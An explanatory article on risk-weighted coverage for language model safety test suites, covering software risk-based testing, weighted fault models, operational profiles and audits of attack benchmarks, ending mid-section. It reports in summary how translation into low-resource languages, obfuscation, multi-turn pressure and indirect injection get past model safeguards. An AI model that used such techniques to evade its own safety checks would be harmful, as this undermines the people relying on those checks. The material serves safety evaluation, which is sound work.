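# Risk-weighted coverage for language model safety test suites

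## Test suites, cells and the idea of weighting by risk

A language model safety test suite is a set of prompts or simulated conversations that developers and outside researchers use to measure how often a model breaks a safety standard, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon or writing abuse aimed at an ethnic group. A model could go wrong in far too many situations to test each one, so testers sort the situations into categories and draw examples from each. Risk-weighted coverage measures how much of the whole range those examples reach. It gives each category a weight, whereas a plain count treats all categories alike. The weight may represent the harm a failure in that category would do, the likelihood that someone attempts misuse there, or the category's share of real use.

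### What a test suite contains

A tester sends a prompt to the model, stores the response and passes it to a grader. The grader may be a person, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, or another language model given written instructions. The failure rate is the fraction of responses that the grader marks as breaking the safety standard. When the prompts are attempts to obtain harmful content, many researchers call this fraction the attack success rate.

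Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a large suite of this kind from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public English test set. Their software removed the dangerous words from each request, translated the rest, and filled the gap in the new language. The resulting suite had 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless look-alikes, and a language model graded the responses. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested whole conversations. A second copy of the model under test played a user who pressed for the same harmful thing turn after turn, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

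A failure rate is only as reliable as the grading behind it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24% of responses to one group of Yoruba prompts were unsafe, but a small classifier flagged the six responses that figure counts, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

### Dividing the test space into cells

The test space is the set of all situations in which one could test the model's safety behaviour. A taxonomy divides this space into categories, usually by some combination of harm, language, modality (text or images, for example), conversation length and attack type. A cell is one combination of these categories, such as single-turn fraud requests in English.

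Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, used a taxonomy small enough to show in full. They assembled 400 English prompts, 100 for each of four kinds of harm, and produced versions of each prompt in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Four harms in three languages make twelve cells. The grid below also has columns for Igbo and Hausa, which they name as languages to add next.

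| Prompts per cell | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin | Igbo | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and abusive language | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Political manipulation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cultural stereotypes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The grid has a column for each language because safety training, the stage at which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, relies mostly on English examples, and a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in another language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training does not carry over reliably between languages. In the starkest result it cites, from 2023, translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data bypassed GPT-4's safeguards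 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. Newer measurements are lower. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that one small open model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts but gave some in every other language tested, at rates well below 79%.

Neuwinger and colleagues' results give a good reason not to correct for the gap by assuming that every model is somewhat worse outside English. On their HarmBench prompts, the failure rate of Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% after translation, while that of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% throughout. English results were a fair guide to the translated results only for Qwen, and nobody could have known that without running the translated prompts.

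A low failure rate can also mean that the model did not understand the question. Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers grade comprehension separately from harm. Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses to only 1% of Yoruba prompts, but it understood only 8% of them. GPT-4o Mini understood 72%, and its failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Of the six models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash combined high comprehension with low failure rates in all three languages. None of the six is a current flagship, so the rates will become outdated, but any model that is weak in a language can appear safe because it doesn't understand the prompts.

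Modality divides the test space in a similar way. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, measured GPT-5's average attack success rate at 8.1% on tasks with text output and 32.97% on tasks with image output. Most of the models tested were safer on tasks with text output, though GPT-5 was one of two extreme cases.

The effect of conversation length is harder to interpret. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. On the first reply, 85–100% of responses were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38–61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15–44%. The simulated user was adversarial in every conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of sustained pressure. A single classifier also did all the grading. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers Japanese medical conversations,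 found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over only three turns. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) measured truthfulness rather than compliance with harmful requests, and found that the effect depended on the model and the set-up. Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate when the conversation contained misleading material.

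Updating a model also affects cells differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn tests, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. In single-turn tests it was slightly less safe overall, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. An average of all these results would hide most of the differences.

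### Coverage and failure rate

Coverage is the share of cells that a suite has tested to a stated standard, whether or not the model passed. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, the suite covered all twelve cells of its own taxonomy, and all six models produced harmful responses in all three languages. A suite can also find no failures because it tested very few cells.

Any coverage figure depends on two choices, the first of which is the taxonomy. If the Igbo and Hausa columns are added, the same 1,200 prompts cover twelve of twenty cells, or 60%, although the testing has not changed. *aiXamine* (2026) brings together 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, an unusually broad collection, but all of them are in English. Its coverage is wide under a taxonomy without a language dimension, but could not exceed one sixtieth under a taxonomy with sixty languages and the same number of cells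 for each.

The other choice is what standard a cell must meet to count as tested. Anyanwu and colleagues collected 7,200 responses but computed their results from a sample of 2,160, which works out to 30 per model in each cell. Their coverage is complete if the standard is 30 graded responses, but zero if it is 50.

*RACC* (2026) defines coverage differently, by a model's internal representations (the numerical patterns that prompts produce inside it), and needs no grid. The two definitions are related. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, the *RACC* measure rose as the prompts spread over two, five and then ten categories of harm. An advantage of coverage by cells is that a reader can see which situations are missing.

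A plain count of filled cells gives everyday insults the same weight as instructions for dangerous acts, and a tester who wants a higher figure will choose whichever cells are easiest to fill. Software testers faced a version of this problem decades ago.

### How software testers came to use risk

In software testing, risk exposure is the probability that a failure occurs (its likelihood) multiplied by the damage it would do (its impact). Risk-based testing directs effort to the parts of a system where this exposure is highest.

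*Risk Based Testing and Metrics* (Amland, 1999) describes one such scheme for a retail banking system with about 300 on-line transactions and 300 batch programs (programs that process many records in one run). The project ran from June 1994 to October 1995. Midway through programming, the team realized it could not keep its promise to the customer to write out every test in advance. The customer agreed that the team would instead test every function to a minimum level, or floor, whatever its risk, and add extra testing where the risk was highest.

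For on-line transactions, the customer listed the twenty it considered most critical, and the team added any transaction in which testing found more than ten faults. The calculation for batch functions began with a meeting where managers, designers, programmers and maintenance staff agreed on a cost of failure from 1 to 3, once for the vendor and once for the customer, and averaged the two. They then rated each function from 1 to 3 on four signs of probable faults and weighted the signs by importance: 5 for new or changed functionality, 5 for design quality, 3 for complexity and 1 for size.

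The function "Close Account" shows the arithmetic. Its cost was 1 to the vendor and 3 to the customer, an average of 2. It scored 2 on every sign except complexity, where it scored 3, so the weighted ratings add up to 31, and division by the four signs gives 7.75. The team divided this by the highest such average of any function to obtain a probability of 0.74. Cost times probability gave a risk exposure of 1.48. (In his caption Amland puts the highest average at 7.00, which cannot be right, since 7.75 is larger. A probability of 0.74 implies about 10.5, the score of a function rated 3 on everything.)

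The project used fewer hours than the original estimate for conventional testing, which is evidence that the approach did not take too much time. The hours don't show whether it found more of the serious faults, because there was no comparable project tested conventionally.

Fifteen years later the idea had an established literature. Felderer and Schieferdecker (2014), in *A taxonomy of risk-based testing*, classify the methods under three headings. Risk drivers are the reasons for concern, namely functionality, safety and security. Risk assessment covers what receives a risk value and how testers estimate it, by expert judgement or a formal model. The risk-based test process covers how testers use those values at each stage from planning to evaluation. They also note that numerical risk values permit calculation while labels such as low, medium and high permit only sorting, so a weighted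 total needs numerical values. Großmann, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards*, describe how the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 makes risk analysis part of test planning. In PRISMA, an industrial method they review, the business risks include the most heavily used parts of a product and the parts with critical functions.

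### What carries over to language models

The central reasoning also applies to language model safety testing. Testing capacity is limited and some failures are more serious than others, so it makes sense to test more where the likelihood and impact of failure are high, while keeping some minimum everywhere. Three differences make this reasoning harder to apply here.

Amland's team could list the functions it had to test, but a language model accepts any text, in any language, after any earlier conversation. Its testers therefore have to devise their own list of situations, and any situation their taxonomy omits has no cell and can receive no weight. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, rewrote some translated prompts around local groups, events and institutions. For seven of their eight models, the average failure rate on the rewritten HarmBench prompts was lower than on plain translations,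 but the rewritten prompts still exposed failures that the translations missed. A taxonomy that sorts prompts only by harm and language puts both versions in the same cell, so it can't record this difference.

A language model's outputs also vary between runs because it normally picks its words with some randomness, whereas a banking transaction should return the same result each time it receives the same input and data. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer using retrieved documents, acknowledges that repeating its single run might give different results. One safe response is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the standard for counting a cell as tested has to specify how many responses are needed.

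*Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches* (Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker, 2018) includes resistance to deliberate attack among the qualities that software testers must check. But Amland estimated likelihood from the program itself, using its size, complexity and design history. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the failure rate in a cell, which is what the suite is supposed to measure. The likelihood used in a weight therefore has to come mainly from what users ask and what some of them are trying to achieve, and hostile users can change their behaviour once they learn where a model is weak.

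A cell's weight could be its severity, misuse likelihood or traffic share. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the model failed in the cell. Misuse likelihood is how likely someone is to try to use the model for that harm. Traffic share is the fraction of real messages, conversations or users that falls in the cell. Testers can take it from an operational profile, which is software engineers' term for a description of which inputs occur in use and how often.

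## How weighted coverage is calculated

To calculate risk-weighted coverage, a tester adds up the weights of the cells that a suite has tested and divides by the weights of all the cells in the taxonomy:

C = Σ w·c / Σ w

C is the coverage, w is the weight of a cell, and c is 1 if the suite has tested that cell to the stated standard and 0 if it has not. The symbol Σ means the sum, over every cell, of the quantity after it. Cells that the suite never tested still count in the denominator, so each one lowers the coverage in proportion to its weight.

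Only the ratios between the weights affect C. If a tester multiplies every weight by ten, both sums grow tenfold and C stays the same, so the weights can be in any unit and need not add up to 1. But the ratios must be meaningful, so a severity of 100 must stand for a harm ten times as bad as a severity of 10.

If every weight is 1, weighted coverage is the number of tested cells divided by the total number of cells. Counting cells equally is therefore one choice of weights among many. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about safety scores in general. Permissive models score well on a benchmark of mostly harmless requests and cautious models score well on one of mostly harmful requests, so an average over either implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The paper recommends reporting the result for every category before combining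 them.

If c can only be 0 or 1 and the standard is 100 graded responses per cell, a cell with 99 responses adds nothing to the score, while a cell with 100 counts in full. A more gradual version lets c take any value from 0 to 1 and rise with the number of tests. The simplest rule divides the number of graded responses by the number required and caps the result at 1, so 50 responses out of 100 give a c of 0.5. The rest of the formula stays the same.

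### Five cells and two suites

The following example uses invented numbers for an imaginary assistant with a five-cell taxonomy. Suite A tests cells 1 to 3 and suite B tests cells 3 to 5. Traffic shares are fractions of messages. Severities are assumed values on a scale where one failure in the harassment cell does one unit of harm.

| Cell | Traffic share | Severity | Share × severity | Tested by |
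|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harassment in English | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | A |
| 2. Fraud in English | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 | A |
| 3. Self-harm in long English conversations | 0.09 | 100 | 9.00 | A and B |
| 4. Self-harm in a low-resource language | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.99 | B |
| 5. Biological weapons | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10.00 | B |
| All cells | 1 | | 22.69 | |

With equal weights, both suites score 60%, because each covers three of the five cells. With traffic shares as weights, the score is the share of user messages that fall in cells the suite has tested. Suite A scores 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.99, or 99%, and suite B scores 0.09 + 0.0099 + 0.0001 = 0.10, or 10%.

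Each cell's weight is its traffic share multiplied by its severity. This is the harm per message that the assistant would do in that cell if all its responses there were failures. Amland's team calculated a similar measure, risk exposure, for a bank, using the probability of a fault instead of the frequency of use. The five weights add up to 22.69. Suite A's three cells contribute 11.70 (51.6%), and suite B's contribute 19.99 (88.1%). The biological weapons cell receives one message in ten thousand but has 44% of the total weight.

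Suppose the biological weapons severity is 10,000 instead of 100,000 and nothing else changes. The last product falls from 10 to 1, and the total falls from 22.69 to 13.69. Suite A then scores higher than suite B, 85.5% to 80.3%.

| Weight | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 60% |
| Traffic share | 99% | 10% |
| Traffic share × severity | 51.6% | 88.1% |
| Traffic share × severity, with biological weapons at 10,000 | 85.5% | 80.3% |

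Both suites test cell 3, so it adds the same amount to both scores. Suite A's other two cells have a combined weight of 2.70, and suite B's have 0.99 plus 0.0001 times the biological weapons severity. These amounts are equal when the severity is 17,100, and suite B scores higher when it is above that. Two people who put the severity on opposite sides of 17,100 will therefore prefer different suites, even if they agree on every other number and on which prompts each suite contains.

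Publishing only the final percentage hides this. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), a study of language models as graders in a medical setting, calls for any weighted safety metric to be accompanied by evidence that explains the weights and an argument that a good score on one part cannot undermine the safety of the whole. For the five cells, the evidence would include the source of the 100,000 figure and the crossover at 17,100, so that readers could check whether their own estimate falls above or below that point.

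The weights also determine how much an unfinished cell lowers the score. Suppose suite B has run only half the required tests on biological weapons, so c is 0.5 for that cell. Its score drops from 88.1% to 66.1% if the weight is traffic share times severity, and from 60% to 50% if the weights are equal. If the weight is traffic share alone, the score drops by 0.005 percentage points, which no published figure would show.

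### How the drawing of cells changes the score

The number of cells depends on how finely the tester divides the taxonomy. A tester might reasonably split harassment in English into insults, threats, sexual harassment and attacks on a religion, which would give the taxonomy eight cells instead of five. If suite A's prompts test all four new cells, it covers six of the eight, or 75%. Suite B still covers three, or 37.5%. The suites had equal scores before the split, and now suite A's score is twice suite B's, though neither suite has gained or lost a prompt.

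Splitting a cell does not change the scores when cells are weighted by traffic. The four new cells divide the old cell's weight of 0.70 among them, so the scores stay at 99% and 10%. Weighting by traffic times severity also leaves the score unchanged, as long as each new cell keeps a severity of 1. Weighting by severity alone does not, because each new cell would have a weight of 1 and together they would count four times as much as the original. Splitting a cell preserves the total weight only when the weight measures a quantity that is divided among the new cells, such as messages or expected harm.

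Splitting a cell can still change the score through c, and it should. Suppose that all of suite A's harassment prompts are insults, and that insults make up a quarter of the harassment traffic. Under the finer taxonomy only that quarter counts as tested, and suite A's traffic-weighted coverage falls from 99% to 46.5%. Under the coarse taxonomy, suite A got credit for threats it never tested. Merging cells can raise the score. If cells 3 and 4 become a single self-harm cell, suite A's English conversations count as a test of self-harm in every language, and its traffic-weighted coverage rises to 99.99%. With traffic weights, splitting a well-tested cell into many pieces doesn't raise the score, but the score can still be too high when a cell is broader than the prompts that test it.

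*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) measured a similar effect in the scoring of medical answers, where some items on the grading lists combine several requirements. On 512 conversations that all six models had answered, splitting every combined item into separate items lowered the scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grading model and by 0.6 to 2.2 points with another. The ranking of the six models did not change. This suggests that comparisons between models that take the same test are fairly safe, since dividing the items differently affects all of them in a similar way. Comparisons between test suites are less safe, because two suites usually test different cells, and splitting a cell that only one suite tests helps only that suite.

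### An audit of public attack benchmarks

The choice of weights makes an even larger difference in an audit of real benchmarks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) examined how fully the main public benchmarks cover known attacks on language models. They collected 932 research papers, used a language model to extract the attacks each one describes, and sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. The papers supplied 401 of the types, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

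They then placed every attack type in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's targets, taken from STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying security threats. The six columns are techniques, each matched to the defence it gets around. Obfuscation, for example, disguises a request so that filters do not recognise it, and indirect injection hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The grid below gives the number of attack types in each cell and marks the cells that three benchmarks test.

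| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past safety training | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools and systems | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Extracting private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

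The three benchmarks are HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. HarmBench is the source of the requests that Neuwinger and colleagues translated, and the other two test models with access to tools. A benchmark fully covers a cell if it has at least five attack methods or a dedicated set of tests for that cell, and partly covers it if it has one to four methods. By this standard, the benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 (about 17%) if the two partly covered cells are excluded. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells.

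Weighting each cell by the number of attack types in it gives a very different result for the same benchmarks and taxonomy. The six cells then contribute 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 types, or roughly 80%.

Iyer and colleagues report both figures and defend the lower one. They object that the 80% figure measures how much researchers have studied an attack, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Only 27 of the 507 attack types disrupt a service, because few people have worked on such attacks. Yet one of them made models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (chunks of text a model produces while working through a problem), and another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark of harmful questions does not protect a company from an attacker who runs up its bill, however many kinds of question it contains.

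Their own table supports this objection in a way that they do not discuss. The cell for extracting private information through indirect injection has no attack types, because their collection of papers supplied none, and so it has a weight of zero in the 80% figure. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test that cell. A weight taken from the literature thus treats as worthless a kind of attack that two benchmark teams thought worth building tests for. (The same cell contradicts the claim that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same pair.)

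The 80% also overstates how much the benchmarks test. It is the share of attack types in cells that at least one benchmark has reached, and most of those types never appear in a benchmark. About ten of HarmBench's 18 attack methods are in the obfuscation cell, and because of them all 125 types listed there count as covered.

These are good reasons to reject 80% as a measure of safety testing, but they do not show that 25% is correct. The 25% figure gives all 24 cells the same weight, and Iyer and colleagues offer no evidence that the cells are equally dangerous. Some of the attacks on model internals require direct access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which outsiders lack when a developer keeps the model on its own servers. Iyer and colleagues describe the threat of hijacking a model's tools in this way as narrow. A developer that keeps its model on its own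 servers could sensibly give that cell very little weight, but a developer that lets anyone download its model could not sensibly do the same.

The 25% also depends on the grid, whose dimensions Iyer and colleagues call "design choices, not natural kinds". They maintain that the finding holds with a finer or coarser grid. They are right that regrouping the techniques could not fill the row for service disruption, since no benchmark tests anything in it. However, their claim that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage is wrong. If one splits the row for getting past safety training into two kinds of harm, and HarmBench tests both with the same four techniques, coverage rises to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. If one instead splits service disruption into the three subcategories already in their taxonomy, coverage falls to 6 of 36 cells, or 17%.

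Iyer and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and stands to gain from the finding that public tests miss most attacks. They have released the taxonomy and the record of which benchmark tests which cell, so readers can substitute other weights. Neither of their two percentages uses severity or traffic. The empty row for service disruption is a firmer result than either percentage because it does not depend on weights.

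### Weighted fault models

*A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage* (Brinksma, Stoelinga and Brandán Briones, 2006) sets out the mathematics of weighted coverage for ordinary software. The paper criticizes the measures then in use, which counted how many statements, branches or states of a program a test suite had visited. These measures could give different scores to two programs that behaved identically but were written differently, which is the software version of the problem with splitting cells. They also treated all failures as equally serious.

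The weighted fault model assigns a weight to every possible trace, which is a sequence of inputs and outputs such as one complete exchange with a chat server. Correct behaviour has weight zero, and errors have positive weights that increase with severity. The absolute coverage of a suite is the sum of the weights of all the errors its tests could detect, counting each error once even if several tests could detect it. Dividing by the total weight of all possible errors gives the relative coverage. This is the formula C = Σ w·c / Σ w with a separate cell for every trace. Because the weights depend on the program's behaviour, rewriting its code or specification in an equivalent form does not change the score.

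Brinksma and colleagues point out that behaviour alone does not determine the weights, since the same bug matters far more in the control system of a nuclear power plant than in an electronic game. The person applying the model therefore has to supply them. The model also assumes a specification that defines which outputs are errors. Testers of language models have no such specification and rely on graders, who can be wrong.

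One technical difficulty carries over directly to language models. A program can run for any length of time, so there are infinitely many traces. Their weights may add up to infinity, which would make the division meaningless. Brinksma and colleagues propose two solutions. The tester can ignore errors beyond a certain number of steps, or give errors less weight the later they occur.

The coverage score depends heavily on the rate of discounting. In a model of a small chat service with two users and two chat sessions, all possible two-step tests together covered 91% of the total weight with the heaviest of three discounts, 26% with a lighter one and 18% with the lightest. A tester can provably always choose a discount so that tests up to any given length cover as little of the total weight as desired. A high score from short tests may therefore reflect the discount more than the tests. Longer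 tests did not always score higher either. With the middle discount, ten automatically generated tests of 40 steps covered 73% of the weight, while ten of 45 steps covered 47%.

Conversations with a language model have no natural end, so a taxonomy that includes conversation length needs a way to keep the total weight finite. It can discount later turns or base the weights on the lengths of real conversations. Discounting would be awkward because it would give the least weight to the late turns, where the models that Salmani and Lewis tested did worst. Weights based on real conversations can also be checked against data.

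### Risk remaining and actual coverage

The 2006 measure counts an error as covered if a test could detect it. This overstates coverage when the output varies between runs, because a faulty system may behave correctly during the test. In *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, Stoelinga and Timmer (2009) replaced this measure with two that account for how often the tester observed the system. One is the risk that remains after a system has passed a suite, and the other is actual coverage, the extent to which the tests have shown faults to be absent.

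In an example from the slides that Stoelinga and Timmer presented with the paper, a system has thirteen places where a fault could be, and a suite tests six of them, so the coverage is 6/13, or 46%. If each of the seven untested places has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and each fault would cost $10, the remaining risk is 7 × 0.1 × $10 = $7. Coverage is a proportion that describes the tested part of the system, while risk is the expected damage for the whole system.

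In the full version, each place has a weight w for severity and two probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that the system has a fault there at all. The second, r, is the chance that a faulty system misbehaves on any one trial. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) reduces p to

p′ = q·p / (q·p + 1 − p), where q = (1 − r)ⁿ

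Here q is the chance that a faulty system would have behaved correctly in all n trials. The remaining risk is the sum of w·p′ over all places. Actual coverage is again Σ w·c / Σ w, where c is the proportion by which the tests have reduced the probability of a fault, (p − p′)/p. This is a principled way to grade c, because it derives the value of each further test from what the test reveals.

Stoelinga and Timmer's worked example is a drinks machine with a starting risk of 10 units. A tester inserts 20 cents twice, and the machine correctly gives tea once and coffee once. The place just after the coin has a weight of 22.5, a 5% chance of a fault, and a 40% chance that a fault would show on any one trial. The two correct results lower the chance of a fault there to about 1.9% and reduce the risk by 0.707. One further observation, after the coffee, reduces the risk by 0.129, leaving 9.164. Stoelinga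 and Timmer also show how to choose the best tests in advance. Two tests of the same length chosen this way are expected to reduce the risk by 1.731, about twice as much as repeating the original test. The first inserts 10 cents, because a fault is more likely after that coin and more likely to show.

The two measures can give the same tests different values. In the drinks machine example, the two observations after the coin add 14.1 units of weight to actual coverage, and the single observation after the coffee adds 12.9. But the observations after the coin reduced risk more than five times as much, because a fault was more likely there to begin with. The measures agree if every place has the same p. In the five-cell example, if p is the same in every cell and a passed test rules out a fault completely, suite A leaves a risk of 10.99 times p and suite B leaves 2.70 times p, where 10.99 and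 2.70 are the total weights of the cells that each suite did not test.

The formula also shows how many responses a cell might need. Suppose, again with invented values, that a cell has an even chance of having a weakness and that the weakness, if present, produces an unsafe response one time in twenty. Ten safe responses give a c of 0.25, fifty give 0.86 and a hundred give 0.99. If the weakness produces an unsafe response only once in a thousand times, a hundred safe responses give a c of 0.05. A standard of 100 responses per cell would count the cell as fully tested in both cases.

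The method describes a system that has passed, on the assumption that developers repair any failure and test again. This fits language models badly, because they seldom pass in this sense, and none of the six that Anyanwu and colleagues tested did. An earlier thesis, *Evaluating and predicting actual test coverage* (Timmer, 2008), avoids this problem by counting a fault as completely covered if a test has shown that it is present, and as partly covered if a test has increased confidence that it is absent. This definition is closer to what testers of language models need, because a cell full of failures has still been tested.

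The method also assumes that faults occur independently, so a correct result in one place is no evidence about any other. This is doubtful for language models. A model that handles self-harm badly in a low-resource language may well handle fraud badly in the same language, because a shortage of training data could cause both. Tests in one cell would then carry some information about neighbouring cells, which the formula does not use. Stoelinga and Timmer admit that the assumption is strict and describe their simple model as a starting point for more complicated ones.

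Stoelinga and Timmer also acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to find. "To compute numbers, we have to start with numbers", they write in their slides. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which means varying each uncertain input and measuring how much the result changes. The crossover at 17,100 is a simple example. A tester may not know whether the severity of a biological weapons failure is closer to 10,000 or 100,000, but can still tell that the choice between suites A and B depends on it.

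## Weights taken from real traffic

A company that runs a chat service can count how many user messages fall in each cell, so traffic share takes less guesswork to estimate than severity or misuse likelihood. Software engineers were testing programs according to how people use them well before there were language models to test.

### Operational profiles

In slides on software reliability, Musa (1999) gives part of a telephone system's operational profile, which lists the probability of each function. Answered voice calls with no pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. A tester who follows this profile uses fax calls for 15% of the tests. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches engineers to combine Musa's profiles with how critical each operation is when they allocate test cases and staff.

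Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, put the idea in mathematical form. Every possible input has a probability of selection, and these probabilities add up to 1. The chance that the program fails on its next input is the total probability of all the inputs on which it fails. They warn that a profile of every single input is often far too detailed to obtain, and that even a crude one takes considerable work. Cells are a crude profile. If w is a cell's traffic share and f is the failure rate in that cell, the overall failure rate is

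F = Σ w·f

This gives traffic-weighted coverage a concrete meaning that equal weights lack. In the invented five-cell example, suite A covers 99% of messages. The two cells it never tested can add at most one percentage point to F, even if the assistant fails every time in them. Suite B covers 10% of messages, so its untested cells could add up to 90 points. Both limits assume that the prompts in each tested cell resemble what users send there. But for suite A, one percentage point is 10,000 messages in every million, including all 100 about biological weapons.

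### Faults found and reliability delivered

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), a longer version of the same work, compares debug testing, in which the tester looks for failures where they seem most likely, with operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures to occur. Developers disagreed strongly about which to use. Followers of the Cleanroom method generally did no debug testing, an idea that alarmed experienced developers of flight-control software.

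Earlier studies compared testing methods by how likely they were to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues instead compared them by how often the program would fail in use after the testers had repaired everything they found. The two comparisons can rank methods differently, because a method that is good at finding failures may find mostly trivial ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with an older study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

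Neither method was better in every case that Frankl and colleagues analysed. Debug testing does better when testers guess correctly where the important faults are. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first and also gives an estimate of the program's reliability, but only if the profile matches real use. The analysis assumes that a repair never introduces a new failure. That is a poor assumption for language models, because an update can make some cells safer and others less safe, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5.

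Delivered reliability also counts all failures equally, however severe they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the five-cell assistant fails on 1% of harassment messages and half of biological weapons messages. A million messages then produce 7,000 harassment failures and 50 biological weapons failures. Halving the harassment failures prevents 3,500 failures, seventy times as many as eliminating the biological weapons failures. At the severities in the example, however, halving the harassment failures prevents 3,500 units of harm, while eliminating the biological weapons failures prevents 5 million.

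Frankl and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes a failure, and they suggest one could apply their results separately to failures of each level of severity.

### The same model with a different mix of tasks

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks, drawn from a stated profile, without a failure. It estimates a success rate for each type of task, combines these rates by domain, such as coding or reasoning, and combines the domains into an overall estimate for the model. The weights at each stage represent how often users bring that type of task. The calculation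 uses a range of prior assumptions, so it produces a range of estimates.

To see how much the profile matters, they changed only the weights on two reading tests, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level). Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.0% of the BoolQ questions and 84.0% of the RACE-H questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 90.9% and 55.2%. When they raised the weight on RACE-H from 10% to 90%, the estimates for Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, but those for GPT-4o fell sharply. A plain weighted average of the raw scores shows the size of the effect.

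| Weight on RACE-H | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.4% | 87.3% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 58.8% |

The gap grows when users need several successes in a row. GPT-4o would complete ten tasks without a failure about 26% of the time with a success rate of 87.3% per task, but only about 0.5% of the time with a rate of 58.8%.

The GPT-4o figures may be wrong. The model is last of four on RACE-H in the paper's results table, but second in its description of the reliability estimates for the same test. Even if the figures are wrong, it follows from the formula that the more a model's results vary between cells, the more its overall figure depends on the weights. Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini had a failure rate of 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba. Its overall rate would be 18.2% if 1% of requests were in Yoruba and the rest in English, and 29.5% if half were in Yoruba.

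Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues took their standard weights from the sizes of the benchmarks, which do not reflect what people ask. They based none of the profiles in these experiments on real use. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, so their method does not apply to failures that build up over a long conversation.

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argues that reliability should be assessed for specified users, because two people with different habits can have very different experiences of the same model. For example, someone who used the five-cell assistant only to talk about self-harm in the low-resource language would have a profile with all its weight in cell 4. Suite A would cover none of that person's traffic, even though it covers 99% of the assistant's traffic overall.

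### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with access to its own logs can get the mix of tasks from real conversations without writing a profile. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced one such method, called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical details. The method has five steps.

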